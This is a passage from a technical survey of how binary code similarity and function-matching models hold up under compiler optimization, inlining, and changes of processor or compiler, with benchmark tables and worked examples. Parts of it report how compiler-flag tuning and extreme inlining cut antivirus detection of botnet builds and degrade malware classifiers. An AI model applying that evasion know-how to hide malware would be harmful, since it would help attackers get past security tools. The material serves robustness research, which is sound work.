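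A tester also has to track individual functions across optimization levels. *REFORGE* (2026), a benchmark in which language models name decompiled functions, found that identifiers taken from debugging information changed for about 86% of functions between the two lowest levels. It identifies each function by its name and where it is declared in the source code, and compares scores only for functions that exist at both the lowest and highest levels.

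Suppose a model correctly names 90% of a program's 50 short functions and 50% of its 50 long ones at O0, for an overall score of 70%. If the compiler absorbs all the short functions into their callers at O3, the score drops to 50%, even though none of the remaining functions has become harder to name. The paired comparison avoids this error, but it excludes every function that the compiler absorbed. That group can be large. *N2NMatcher* (2026) found exact one-to-one counterparts for only 39.9% of functions when two builds used the same compiler at different optimization levels.

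### Results for newer models

Newer models have much higher average scores. Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 random queries across optimization levels, each with a pool of 10,000 functions and inlining switched off. Besides jTrans and HermesSim, they tested CLAP, a transformer that learned to align machine code with explanations of its source, and DeJina, a source-code model they fine-tuned on decompiled code. Recall@1 was 0.569 for jTrans, 0.838 for CLAP, 0.946 for HermesSim and 0.958 for DeJina. The team did not report scores for each pair of optimization levels, so the models may still perform poorly at O0 despite these averages.

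For CLAP, at least, they probably do. Valenzuela and Kinder (2026), in *Pretraining on Call Graphs*, retested CLAP and jTrans on BinaryCorp with 1,999 candidates per query and reported the lowest and highest Recall@1 among the pairs of levels:

| Model | Overall | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| jTrans | 0.579 | 0.341 | 0.864 |
| jTrans with call-graph context | 0.817 | 0.732 | 0.912 |
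| CLAP | 0.758 | 0.650 | 0.884 |
| CLAP with call-graph context | 0.867 | 0.802 | 0.933 |

jTrans scored lower here than in its original test, despite a pool one fifth the size. One likely reason is that Valenzuela and Kinder discarded pairs whose two versions had the same sequence of operations. The programming language also matters. CLAP scored 0.889 on C functions and 0.725 on C++ functions, which made up about four fifths of the test.

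The variants with call-graph context add a graph neural network that updates each function's embedding using the functions it calls, up to two calls away. This helps because a function's callees may change less than its own body. When CLAP's embeddings of a function's two versions were entirely dissimilar, the network still matched more than half of these functions. But the error rate for CLAP with context was about three times as high on the worst pair as on the best (0.198 against 0.067). The context also made the embeddings worse for predicting function names.

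Optimization is still a problem when matching starts from source code. SBIND, Yang and colleagues' tool for matching source functions directly to binary ones, ranked the right function first for 79.9% of queries overall but 66.4% at O2. Optimization affected its accuracy more than the choice of processor did.

### Flags outside the standard levels

The standard optimization levels are preset combinations of compiler flags. GCC has more than 200 optimization flags, and Ren and colleagues calculated that O3 turns on less than 48% of the available options. Developers can combine the flags freely, so there are far too many combinations to test one by one.

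Ren and colleagues built BinTuner to search for the combinations that change a program most. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines and mutates them to make the next. A solver first rejects flags that conflict. BinTuner then compiles the program, measures how far the result is from the O0 build, and repeats until the gains become negligible. The measure is normalized compression distance:

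NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)),

where *C* is the compressed length of a program's code and *xy* is the two programs joined together. If *x* compresses to 100 kilobytes, *y* to 120 and the two together to 180, the distance is (180 − 100)/120 ≈ 0.67. If *y* is a copy of *x*, the joined file compresses to about the same size as *x* alone and the distance is close to 0.

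Compression is a crude but fast measure. On two small programs, the search took 42 minutes with it and 75.8 hours with BinHunt, a tool that compares the logic of code blocks and the structure of control-flow and call graphs. The team therefore used BinHunt only to check the results. In all 42 combinations of program and compiler, BinTuner found a build that differed more from O0 than any standard level did. This took between 279 and 1,881 compilations. By BinHunt's score, these builds differed from O0 by an average of 18% more than O3 did for LLVM, and 15% more for GCC. For Coreutils compiled with GCC, BinHunt matched 37% of control-flow edges between O0 and O3, but only 11% between O0 and BinTuner's build.

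No single set of flags worked for every program. In one LLVM benchmark, loop unrolling, vectorization, jump tables and inlining accounted for just over half of the effect, but in Coreutils compiled with GCC, no flag accounted for more than 10%. The Coreutils binaries compiled at Os also differed from those at O0 by 20% more than the O3 binaries did, so O3 isn't always the worst case even among the standard levels.

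BinTuner does not take the tested model into account, but it looks for extreme builds, so its results are a stress test and do not estimate accuracy on ordinary software. Unusual flags do occur in practice. Ren and colleagues collected Mirai botnet samples for a year and traced up to 42% of them to non-default settings. When they ran BinTuner on the source code of another botnet, LightAidra, the number of antivirus scanners that flagged its 32-bit Intel build fell from 46 to 14. The scanners that still flagged it matched signatures in the program's data or its calls to outside software interfaces (APIs) rather than in its code.

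Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *BinCodex*, turned this search into a benchmark. They found that many builds tuned only for distance from O0 resembled O3, so they ran BinTuner with five goals. Builds in groups Ot0 to Ot3 are tuned to differ as much as possible from O0, O1, O2 and O3 respectively, and those in Ot4 are tuned to differ from all four. On Ot2, Recall@1 was 0.537 for Asm2Vec, 0.571 for SAFE and 0.726 for OPTango, a transformer designed for this problem. All the tools they compared did worse on Ot4 than on the default levels.

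*OPTango* (Geng, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used the same five goals on the SPEC benchmark programs and reported results by program size. The pool contained an O0 and an O2 version of every function. Each cell gives Recall@1 first for queries built at O1 and O3, then for queries built with non-default flags.

| Functions in the program | SAFE | Asm2Vec | jTrans | OPTango |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
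| 200 to 2,000 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| More than 2,000 | 0.40 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.44 |

Unusual compiler flags hardly lower these models' scores on small programs, but lower them by 11 to 14 points on large ones. Larger programs provide a larger pool and also give the compiler more opportunities to optimize, and this test does not separate the two causes.

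The effect also depends on what the pool contains. In the middle group, jTrans scored 0.66 on Ot0 but 0.81 on Ot3, which is higher than its score on the default levels. Code tuned to differ from O3 probably ends up more similar to the O0 or O2 version already in the pool. A claim of robustness to "non-default flags" is therefore incomplete without the search objective and the builds the model had to match.

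### Diagnosing a missed match

When a model misses a match, a tester can look for the cause by comparing the two compiled versions of the function, starting with their lengths. jTrans accepts at most 512 tokens and CLAP 1,024, and Valenzuela and Kinder attribute both models' losses on large functions to these limits. If only one version exceeds the limit, the model is comparing different parts of the function.

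Simple counts can measure how much the structure has changed. TikNib, which Kim and colleagues built to accompany BinKit, compares functions by the relative differences between such counts. For `sum8`, the number of instructions differs by (19 − 11)/19 ≈ 42% and the number of blocks by (4 − 1)/4 = 75%, and neither version makes any calls.

Optimization can remove the strings and constants that seem most distinctive. GCC may replace a call that copies a fixed string with instructions that write the string's bytes directly into memory, which removes both the call and the reference to the string. When a compiler replaces division by 255 with multiplication, an unfamiliar constant replaces the 255. In `sum8`, the 7 from the loop test is gone at O3, and the 8 that appears there is a shift distance in bytes, unrelated to the array's length. A tester should list the strings, constants and calls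 in both versions, then check which of them the model's preprocessing keeps.

**Data flow.** Even if those clues survive, changes in how values pass between instructions may cause failures. Shi and colleagues examined failures by hand in a test that varied the optimization level, compiler and word size. Changes in data flow explained 17 of the 44 failures unique to HermesSim, compared with 6 of the 31 unique to DeJina. HermesSim compares graphs of dependencies, whereas DeJina relies more on names and strings in the decompiled text. That reliance also causes failures. In one case, DeJina gave a true pair a score of 0.63 because the decompiler had recovered variable names on only one side. When the team copied those names to the other side, the score rose to 0.75 and the match moved to first place.

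The same method of editing one thing and scoring again can expose instructions that reveal the compiler but don't affect what the function computes. In *Improving Binary Code Similarity Transformer Models by Semantics-Driven Instruction Deemphasis*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023) compiled the Coreutils function `xrealloc` with GCC at O3 and with Clang at O0. jTrans scored the pair 0.3. The GCC version began with `endbr64`, a security marker that does not affect the result. Adding it to the Clang version raised the score to 0.60.

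The cause was in the training data. Xu and colleagues sampled two dissimilar pairs for every similar one, but among pairs where only one function contained `endbr64`, the ratio was 27 to 1. The model had learned to treat the mismatch as evidence that the functions were different. To find such instructions systematically, the team removes an instruction *i* from a function *f* and measures how far the embedding moves:

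importance = 1 − cos(emb(*f*), emb(*f* without *i*)).

In the GCC version, `endbr64` had an importance score of 0.1, while the call to `realloc`, the function's main operation, scored 0.05. The team then traces backwards from values that optimization tends to preserve, such as the return value, to find the instructions that contribute to them. An instruction with high importance that contributes to none of these values is probably an artifact of the compiler. Section 9 describes how to train a model to ignore such instructions.

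A broader check is whether the optimization level can be predicted from the embeddings. Valenzuela and Kinder trained a single linear layer to distinguish five levels. It reached an F1 score of 0.743 on jTrans's embeddings and 0.295 on CLAP's. CLAP also matches functions across levels better than jTrans, as one would expect if its embeddings contain less information about the compiler. However, two models are too few to establish the link.

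## Testing when functions have been inlined

Most similarity tests assume that each function in one build has exactly one counterpart in the other. Inlining breaks this assumption, so some of the benchmarks in section 2 turn inlining off.

### How a compiler decides what to inline

*A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) traces how the LLVM compiler decides whether to inline a call. LLVM first rules out calls it cannot inline, such as most recursive calls and calls whose target is unknown until the program runs. For every other call, it estimates a cost from the instructions of the callee (the function being called) and compares that cost with a threshold. The threshold starts at 5 for Oz, 50 for Os, 225 for O1 and O2, and 250 for O3. LLVM raises it for code estimated to run often and lowers it for code estimated to run rarely.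 If the cost is below the threshold, LLVM copies the callee's body into the caller.

If LLVM estimates a cost of 240 for a call, it inlines the call at O3 but not at O2. But if the callee is static, meaning that only code in the same source file can call it, and this is the last remaining call to it, the cost starts at −15,000 instead of zero. The total is then −14,760, so LLVM inlines the call even at Oz.

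From O1 upwards, GCC inlines static functions that have only one call, so large functions can be inlined too. Jia, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?*, found a function of 19,083 lines in Binutils that GCC had copied into a caller of fewer than ten lines. Inlining can also be nested, because the compiler may copy a function that already contains code from its own callees.

### Why one-to-one matching fails

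If the compiler inlines every call to a static function, the function disappears from the binary. If other source files can call a function, the compiler normally keeps the original alongside the inlined copies. Abusabha and colleagues found 2,070 functions in Coreutils at O0. At O3, LLVM inlined 1,183 of them, of which it removed 997 and kept 186. The copies can also be spread across many callers. In OpenSSL, Jia and colleagues found source functions with copies in more than 800 binary functions.

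A small calculation shows what this does to an embedding. Suppose a compiler copies a 20-instruction function into a 180-instruction caller, and a model represents each function by the average of its instruction vectors. Let the average for the small function be the unit vector *c*, and the average for the caller's own code be the unit vector *r*, at right angles to *c*. The embedding of the merged function is

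*m* = (20*c* + 180*r*)/200 = 0.1*c* + 0.9*r*,

and its length is √(0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.906. Its cosine similarity to the original small function is 0.1/0.906 ≈ 0.11, and its similarity to the caller without the inlined code is 0.9/0.906 ≈ 0.99. An analyst searching for the caller would still find it. An analyst searching for the small function would probably miss the copy, because every unrelated function that scores above 0.11 ranks higher. If the two bodies were equally long, both similarities would be 0.71. Real compilers also optimize the merged code, which changes the instructions of both parts.

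*Cross-Inlining Binary Function Similarity Detection*, a later paper by Jia, Fan and colleagues (2024), gives a real example from OpenSSL. The function `do_free_upto` lacks a check for a null value, which lets a remote attacker cause a denial of service. At O3, GCC inlined the function into five others, including `CMS_final` and `CMS_decrypt`. Existing similarity tools gave scores below 50% when comparing `do_free_upto` with these two functions, although both contain the flaw.

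### How common inlining is and what it costs

For their earlier study, Jia and colleagues compiled 88 projects into more than 32 million binary functions. Using debugging information, they counted a binary function as containing inlined code if its instructions came from more than one source function. In GNU packages, the share of such functions rose from 2.7% at O0 to 18.4% at O1, 26.4% at O2 and 39.3% at O3. Across compilers and processors, it was usually between 30% and 40% at O3. It reached 57.9% in a release build of Chromium, and more than 70% in Coreutils when the compiler could also inline across source files. A function with inlined code typically contained two to four other source functions.

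Abusabha and colleagues instead report the share of functions that the compiler inlined somewhere. This share averaged about 33% at O1, O2 and O3, and 20% at Oz. These percentages are not comparable with Jia's, because a helper function copied into 100 callers counts once here but affects 100 functions in Jia's ratio. The share was 0.83% even at O0, because programmers can mark a function to be inlined at every level. The compiler option that disables inlining does not override this mark, so a tester who needs a build without inlined code has to check the compiled binary.

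To separate inlining from other optimizations, Jia and colleagues kept only source functions that had a binary version at every setting. They compared functions with and without inlined code in their optimized version. CodeCMR, a neural model that matches binary functions to source code, lost about 30% of its Recall@1 between O0 and O3 on functions with inlined code, but very little on the others. Its Recall@1 was nearly 80% when the inlined code was shorter than the function's own code and zero when it was longer. SAFE's similarity scores dropped by about 20% across optimization levels without inlining and by more than 40% with it.

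Inlining may not explain the whole difference, because functions that make no inlinable calls may be simpler to begin with. Amouei, Fung and Charland (2026) make this point about a similar comparison in their paper *FIN*.

Jia and colleagues also report a 40% loss in vulnerability detection, but this is a drop in similarity scores, not in the number of vulnerabilities found. They used Vulseeker, a graph-based model, to compare vulnerable functions compiled without inlining against ordinary O3 builds. The average score was 0.94 for matches without inlined code, 0.81 when other functions had been inlined into the vulnerable function, and 0.56 when the vulnerable function had itself been inlined into another. At high optimization levels, about 30% of the vulnerable functions had been inlined into another function. A search would not necessarily miss 40% of these functions, because their rank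 also depends on the scores of the wrong candidates.

The team also tested BinXray, which checks whether a known patch is present. When its reference functions came from builds without inlining, it correctly classified only about two fifths of the vulnerable functions that contained inlined code. For most of the rest, it reported that it could not analyse the function. This failure is less dangerous than a low similarity score because the analyst knows the function still needs checking.

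### Five tasks under ordinary and extreme inlining

Abusabha and colleagues tested 20 models on five tasks. They used both ordinary builds and builds with what they call extreme inlining, which uses existing compiler options to push inlining well beyond the standard levels without changing the source code or the compiler. In Coreutils, this raised the share of inlined functions to 79.64%.

The team tested six function similarity models (Asm2Vec, BinShot, Gemini, Trex, jTrans and SAFE) on function pairs without inlined code, pairs in which one function contained inlined code, and pairs in which one function came from a build with extreme inlining. Average recall was 6.2% lower with ordinary inlining and 21.2% lower with extreme inlining. Precision changed much less, so most of the added errors were missed matches.

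These figures cover only functions that appeared at every optimization level, so they leave out the functions that vanished. The team also counted any score above 0.5 as a match for every model, although the best threshold can differ greatly between models, as section 1 showed. Choosing a threshold for each model might recover some of the lost recall.

Asm2Vec was an exception and did worse on pairs without inlining. Almost half of the 23,378 pairs in its test set compared O0 with Oz. Asm2Vec learns from random walks through a function's control-flow graph, and the team found that walks at O0 differ greatly from walks at higher levels. The result therefore reflects the mix of optimization levels and does not show that inlining helps Asm2Vec.

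AsmDepictor, which generates a function's name from its instructions, did slightly better on functions with ordinary inlining. The researchers attribute this to the extra context from the inlined code. Under extreme inlining, its performance fell by 24.0%. SymLM, which builds the name from a fixed list of words, got worse with ordinary inlining, and its performance fell by 75.7% under extreme inlining. The researchers suspect that SymLM needed much more training data than it received.

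The team trained six classifiers for malware detection and six for malware family classification, all on 62 counts per program, such as the number of loops or calls. Extreme inlining changes many of these counts. In Coreutils, for example, it left fewer but larger loops.

The detectors had an average accuracy of 0.98 on malware collected in the wild, but 0.77 on variants of the Mirai and Gafgyt botnets that the team compiled with extreme inlining. Accuracy in sorting malware into ten families fell from 0.87 to 0.44. There were 100 variants of each botnet, so a classifier that labelled them all Mirai would have scored 0.50.

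These drops may also have causes other than inlining. The original samples came from malware collections, but the team compiled the variants itself and reports no control group of the same source code compiled normally. The detectors also relied heavily on the number of instructions the feature extractor did not recognize. The team traced this to one memory-filling instruction common in the malware. That number can change with the compiler even if inlining stays the same.

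The team tested a possible defence by adding other variants with extreme inlining to the detectors' training data. The average accuracy of the two neural networks on new variants rose from 0.73 to 0.83 because they raised fewer false alarms, but they also missed more malware, so their recall fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The other classifiers benefited little.

**Vulnerability detection.** The team took 12 vulnerable functions from two routers' firmware and searched for them in OpenSSL compiled with and without ordinary inlining. The table gives the MRR over the first 100 results.

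| Router | OpenSSL build | Trex | Asm2Vec | SAFE | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netgear | without inlining | 0.550 | 0.256 | 0.125 | 0.049 |
| Netgear | with inlining | 0.625 | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| TP-Link | without inlining | 0.286 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.321 |
| TP-Link | with inlining | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The average drop was 69%, but Trex's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) rose on the Netgear functions. There were only four of these, so moving one from second place to first adds 0.125 to the MRR. The team found that the MRR rose because one function had moved up, even though the other three had moved down.

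Inlining can also make a vulnerable function easier to find. On the TP-Link set, Trex ranked `BN_dec2bn` 1,044th when it was a separate function and 14th after the compiler copied it into `BN_asc2bn`, a short wrapper around it.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in what they need and in which searches they can help:

| Approach | Examples | What it needs | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|---|
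| Simulate inlining with fixed rules | BinGo, Asm2Vec | callees that still exist as separate functions | the caller |
| Normalize inlining with a trained predictor | FIN | the same, plus training builds with debugging information | the caller |
| Locate inlined bodies, then label or remove them | BINO, ReIFunc | a copy that is still recognizable | the inlined function, or the caller after removal |
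| Match parts of functions | CI-Detector | only the two functions | either |

BinGo and Asm2Vec copy selected callees into their callers before comparing functions. BinGo's rules favour callees that call only library functions, or that have many callers and make few calls themselves. Asm2Vec also requires the callee to be less than 60% as long as the caller, unless the caller is very short.

Jia and colleagues compared these rules with the inlining that compilers actually did. Between O0 and O3, BinGo missed about 40% of the inlined functions, and nearly three quarters of the functions it chose to inline did not need inlining. Asm2Vec's length limit is also a poor guide, since half of all inlined functions were longer than the caller's own code. BinGo increased the overlap in source code between the two functions in a pair by only about 5%.

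Both tools expand the query and the candidate, but expanding both is rarely necessary. In Jia's data, 70% of pairs already contained the same source functions, 29% needed expansion on one side and only 1% needed it on both. The 70% covers only functions that exist in both builds, which is probably one reason it is higher than the 39.9% of exact counterparts that *N2NMatcher* found (section 3).

**Predicting the compiler's choice.** FIN replaces the fixed rules with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest is trained to predict which callees GCC and Clang inline at both O2 and O3, and FIN copies the predicted callees into their callers, whatever the binary's optimization level. The predictions had an F1 score of 0.67 for GCC and 0.78 for Clang, while no set of fixed rules scored above 0.30.

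The most useful feature was the distance in the binary between a callee and its callers. In GCC builds, it averaged 10 kilobytes for inlined callees and 171 kilobytes for the rest, probably because compilers usually inline within one source file, and functions from the same source file sit close together in the binary.

Amouei and colleagues then searched pools of 500 functions compiled at O3 for matches to functions compiled at O0. The table gives the MRR for functions without inlined callees, then for functions with them, before and after FIN.

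| Model and compiler | No inlined callees | Inlined callees | Inlined callees, with FIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, GCC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CLAP, Clang | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| jTrans, GCC | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| jTrans, Clang | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Trex, GCC | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Trex, Clang | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The largest gain the team reports, 21.54%, is relative and comes from an easier pair of levels, where Trex's MRR rose from 0.28 to 0.34. For Clang code in the table, FIN closed between a fifth and a quarter of the gap between the two kinds of function. Some of that gap may come from differences in complexity, which inlining could not remove. FIN's mistakes did little harm. On functions that inlining had not affected, FIN made a negligible difference in 77% of the experiments.

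Inlined code is hard to locate because it lacks the instructions that usually mark the start and end of a function, and the optimizer may scatter its instructions, as *FSmell* (2023) explains. *BINO* (Binosi, Polino and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by fingerprinting known functions in advance. It covers methods of the C++ container classes `std::vector`, `std::map` and `std::deque`. For each method, BINO generates small programs that call it, compiles them with inlining and records the control-flow graph of the inlined part. It labels each block with the kinds of instruction and the calls it contains, then looks for similar subgraphs in the target binary.

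On GitHub projects compiled at O2 and O3, BINO had 72% precision and 56% recall. The test excluded inlined copies with fewer than six blocks, so recall over all copies would be lower. Results also varied widely between methods. For `std::vector::reserve`, recall was 3% or less, because programs often call it right after creating a vector and the compiler merges the two operations into a few blocks.

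An analyst can use such a match to label the inlined code or to remove it before comparing the caller. Amouei and colleagues, who describe ReIFunc as another tool that locates inlined function bodies, consider removal risky. After inlining, the optimizer may mix the two functions' code so thoroughly that the inlined part can't be removed cleanly, and a false match could delete essential code. Expanding a caller by mistake only adds unnecessary code, though this can push relevant instructions past a model's length limit.

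**Matching parts.** CI-Detector, from Jia and colleagues' 2024 paper, tests whether one function is present inside another and does not need to know what either of them calls. It uses three graph neural networks, one for each position that the shared function can have:

- In leaf inlining, another function has absorbed it whole.
- In root inlining, it has absorbed other functions.
- In internal inlining, it has absorbed other functions and is itself inside another.

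CI-Detector takes the highest of the three scores. The team compared its AUC with that of existing tools:

| Tool | Leaf | Root | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Graph matching network | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| BinGo | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CI-Detector | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

SAFE, Gemini and the graph matching network perform best on root inlining, where the shared function usually still makes up most of the code. On leaf inlining, which includes the `do_free_upto` case, SAFE is barely better than chance. Both functions in each pair were compiled with the same compiler and optimization level for the same processor, so the comparison covers only differences in inlining.

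CI-Detector had 81% precision and 97% recall on a test with equal numbers of true and false pairs, so it accepted about 0.97 × (1/0.81 − 1) ≈ 23% of the false pairs. At that rate, a search through 10,000 functions would return about 2,300 false alarms, and an analyst would need another method to narrow down the results. Many of the false alarms in the test came from small functions with common behaviour, such as freeing a variable.

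Most of CI-Detector's misses involved small functions inlined into very large ones. In one case, a function with fewer than 30 instructions was inlined into one with 3,651. Under the averaging model above, their similarity would be less than 0.01.

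## Testing across processor architectures and compilers

Makers of routers, cameras and other devices compile the same libraries for different processors, so a search for a known flaw often has to match code across instruction sets. An instruction set defines the instructions, registers and forms of memory access available to programs. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025), a study of moving software between processors, lists calling conventions and memory models as further differences. For some models, changing the compiler on the same processor lowers performance as much as changing the processor, even though a change of processor replaces almost every instruction.

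### One statement on two processors

Take a structure that holds a pointer and an error count, and a statement that updates the count:

```c
struct port { char *buf; int errors; };

p->errors += count(p->buf, 64);
```

With `p` in register `rbx`, a compiler for x86-64 (the 64-bit Intel and AMD instruction set) typically produces four instructions:

```
      mov  rdi, [rbx]       ; first argument: p->buf
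      mov  esi, 64          ; second argument
      call count
      add  [rbx+8], eax     ; add the result to p->errors
```

For a 32-bit ARM processor, with `p` in `r4`, it produces six:

```
      ldr  r0, [r4]         ; first argument: p->buf
      mov  r1, #64          ; second argument
      bl   count            ; call count
      ldr  r3, [r4, #4]     ; load p->errors
      add  r3, r3, r0
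      str  r3, [r4, #4]     ; store the sum
```

An x86 instruction can add directly to a value in memory, whereas ARM needs separate instructions to load the value, add to it and store it. The calling convention, which determines where a function's arguments are passed, puts the first one in `rdi` on x86-64 Linux and in `r0` on ARM. The offset of `errors` is 8 in the 64-bit listing and 4 in the 32-bit listing because it follows a pointer, which takes up 8 bytes in the first and 4 in the second. The offset would therefore also differ between 64-bit and 32-bit x86 code.

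MIPS, which is common in routers, uses separate load and store instructions as ARM does, but passes these arguments in `$a0` and `$a1`. Most MIPS processors execute the instruction that follows a call before the call takes effect, so the compiler may put the instruction that sets the 64 after the call that uses it.

The constant 64, the call to `count` and the single straight block are the same in both listings. Such features usually stay the same across architectures, but there are exceptions. MIPS compilers load a large constant in two 16-bit halves, and MIPS library code often makes calls through a register, so the disassembler has to infer the destination. On 32-bit ARM, almost any instruction can be conditional, so compilers can replace short branches with conditional instructions, which removes those branches from the control-flow graph.

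*Guaranteed Guess* (2025) trains a language model to translate x86 assembly into other instruction sets, and found that translation was more accurate for those whose assembly text overlaps more with x86. Accuracy was 99.4% for ARMv8 (40% overlap), 93.7% for the older ARMv5 (25%) and 89.6% for RISC-V (21%). A result for x86 and ARMv8 may therefore be a poor predictor of results on older or simpler processors.

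### Why separate vocabularies do not transfer

Word-embedding models such as Asm2Vec learn from tokens that occur together, but ARM's `ldr` never occurs next to x86's `rdi`, so nothing in the training text links the two vocabularies.

Suppose one model places x86 `add` at (1, 0) and `call` at (0, 1), and a second model, trained on ARM, places `add` at (0, 1) and the call instruction `bl` at (−1, 0). Both models place the two instructions at right angles, so they have learned the same relationship. The ARM vectors are rotated by 90 degrees because nothing in training favors one rotation over another. As a result, x86 `call` has a cosine similarity of 1 with ARM `add` and 0 with `bl`, its real counterpart.

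Training one such model on several instruction sets at once does not solve the problem because, as Marcelli and colleagues explain, the model learns the syntax of each set but not which instructions correspond across sets. In their test with 100 wrong candidates per query, Asm2Vec had a Recall@1 of 0.49 across optimization levels but 0.02 across processors, and guessing would give 0.01. Trex, which learns partly from execution traces, dropped only from 0.50 to 0.38.

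Tokens missing from the training data have no useful vector. Such tokens appear even in code for familiar processors. In a measurement of SAFE, fewer than 30% of x86-64 functions consisted entirely of known tokens.

One remedy is to put both vocabularies in a shared space. *A Cross-Architecture Instruction Embedding Model for Natural Language Processing-Inspired Binary Code Analysis* (2018) does this for ARM and x86, so that instructions with similar effects lie close together regardless of processor. In *Can a Deep Learning Model for One Architecture Be Used for Others?*, Wang, Sharp and colleagues (2023) use a shared space to apply a model trained on one instruction set to others without modifying it, which helps where training data is scarce.

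### Gemini's attributed graphs

Gemini, published in 2017, avoids the vocabulary problem by describing each block of a control-flow graph with a few attributes, such as the number of instructions, calls, arithmetic operations and numeric constants, rather than the text of its instructions. If 64 counts as the only constant, the x86 block above becomes (4, 1, 1, 1) and the ARM block (6, 1, 1, 1). Three of the four attributes are equal, even though the instructions have no text in common.

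A graph neural network then combines the blocks. Each block *v* has attributes *x*ᵥ and a vector *h*ᵥ, which the network updates several times:

new *h*ᵥ = tanh(*W* *x*ᵥ + *g*(sum of *h*ᵤ over the neighbouring blocks *u*)),

where *W* is a learned matrix and *g* a small learned network. After three rounds, a block's vector reflects blocks up to three jumps away. Gemini adds up the block vectors and multiplies the sum by another learned matrix to get the function's embedding. During training, both functions in a pair pass through the same network, so ARM and x86 functions end up in the same space.

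Marcelli and colleagues tested how much the attributes matter by giving Gemini's type of network different inputs:

| Block attributes | Recall@1, optimization level changed | Recall@1, processor and word size changed |
|---|---|---|
| None, graph shape only | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Counts of 200 instruction names | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Gemini's attributes | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Gemini's attributes gave a large advantage across processors but none across optimization levels. A later type of graph network scored 0.73 across processors using counts of instruction names instead. Its training pairs came from several processors, so it could learn which names correspond across them.

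### Change of processor or change of compiler

Whether changing the processor or the compiler reduces performance more depends on the model's input. When Marcelli and colleagues varied one setting at a time (section 2), a hash of control-flow-graph fragments had an AUC of 0.81 between processors but only 0.68 between compilers. The byte hash Catalog1 had an AUC of 0.85 between compilers but only 0.43 between processors, which is worse than chance.

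Shi and colleagues provide the clearest comparison for learned models, because their compiler test keeps the optimization level fixed. As in section 3, each test had 1,000 queries and a pool of 10,000 functions. The compiler and word-size tests used only x86 code. The table gives Recall@1:

| Model | Compiler, no inlining | Word size, no inlining | Processor, no inlining | Compiler, inlining on | Processor, inlining on |
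|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jTrans | 0.568 | 0.058 | – | 0.509 | – |
| CLAP | 0.816 | 0.254 | – | 0.765 | – |
| Gemini | 0.483 | 0.303 | 0.046 | 0.420 | 0.051 |
| Graph matching network | 0.753 | 0.768 | 0.613 | 0.657 | 0.660 |
| HermesSim | 0.959 | 0.977 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| DeJina | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |

With inlining on, as in most real software, the last three models do about equally well on both changes (a gap of one or two points means little with 1,000 queries). The likely reason is that compilers differ in what they inline, while one compiler makes similar choices for every processor. In *What Makes the Best Decomposition?*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compiled 51 GNU projects with 17 compiler versions for four processor targets. At O1, binaries averaged about 330 functions with GCC and 420 with Clang, but the number stayed similar across processors.

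The most surprising result is in the word-size column, where CLAP's score falls by more than two thirds between 32-bit and 64-bit x86, two versions of one processor family. CLAP's pretraining covered only differences in optimization level and compiler, and Shi and colleagues used it without further training, so it was also being tested on a setting absent from its training. Missing data may not fully explain the drop, because they trained jTrans on their own multi-processor dataset and it did even worse. They attribute both results to changes in register names and memory addressing.

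A mixed test alone would have hidden this weakness. CLAP scored 0.538 when word size, compiler and optimization level all varied, about twice the 0.254 it scored when only word size varied. If about half of the random pairs in the mixed test had the same word size, the expected score would be roughly (0.816 + 0.254)/2 = 0.535, close to the actual result.

**Results for Gemini conflict.** It almost failed across processors in Shi's test but reached 0.64 in Marcelli's. Fan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.96 across processors and 0.80 across compilers. The tests differ in several ways. Shi's pool is 100 times as large as Marcelli's, and Fan's compiler test also varies the optimization level. The make-up of the pool may matter too. If it contains functions built for the query's own processor, a model that partly groups functions by processor will rank those above the true match. A tester can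 check for this by running the same queries against a pool of functions built only for the target's processor and against a mixed pool.

Changing the version of a compiler usually reduces a model's performance only slightly, but the drop can be larger. In Fan's standard dataset, Zeek had an AUC of 0.96 and Trex 0.99 across versions of GCC or Clang. In the firmware dataset, their AUCs were 0.82 and 0.90 across 15 versions of the ARM compiler. Versions of the same compiler can differ greatly. Arm, for instance, rebuilt its compiler on LLVM for version 6.

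As with the obfuscators in section 2, both teams trained HermesSim on the processors and compilers they tested it on, so its high scores don't measure how well it would handle a processor or compiler it hadn't seen.

### Building the query like the target

An analyst with the source code of a vulnerable function can choose the query's optimization level (section 3) and also match the target's processor and compiler. In their firmware search (section 1), Shi and colleagues instead compiled their 54 queries with default x86-64 settings. The firmware was for ARM and MIPS, so HermesSim had to compare code across processor architectures in every search.

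In *Understanding Binary Code Similarity for Real-World Vulnerability Detection*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured what a better query can achieve. They collected about 60,000 firmware images from 200 vendors and could unpack 46,802 of them. About 46% of the collection was for ARM and 45% for MIPS. For each of 402 published vulnerabilities in nine libraries, they compiled the oldest and newest affected versions of the function and several in between. They chose HermesSim for the searches after it beat Trex, Asteria and a graph matching network on BinKit.

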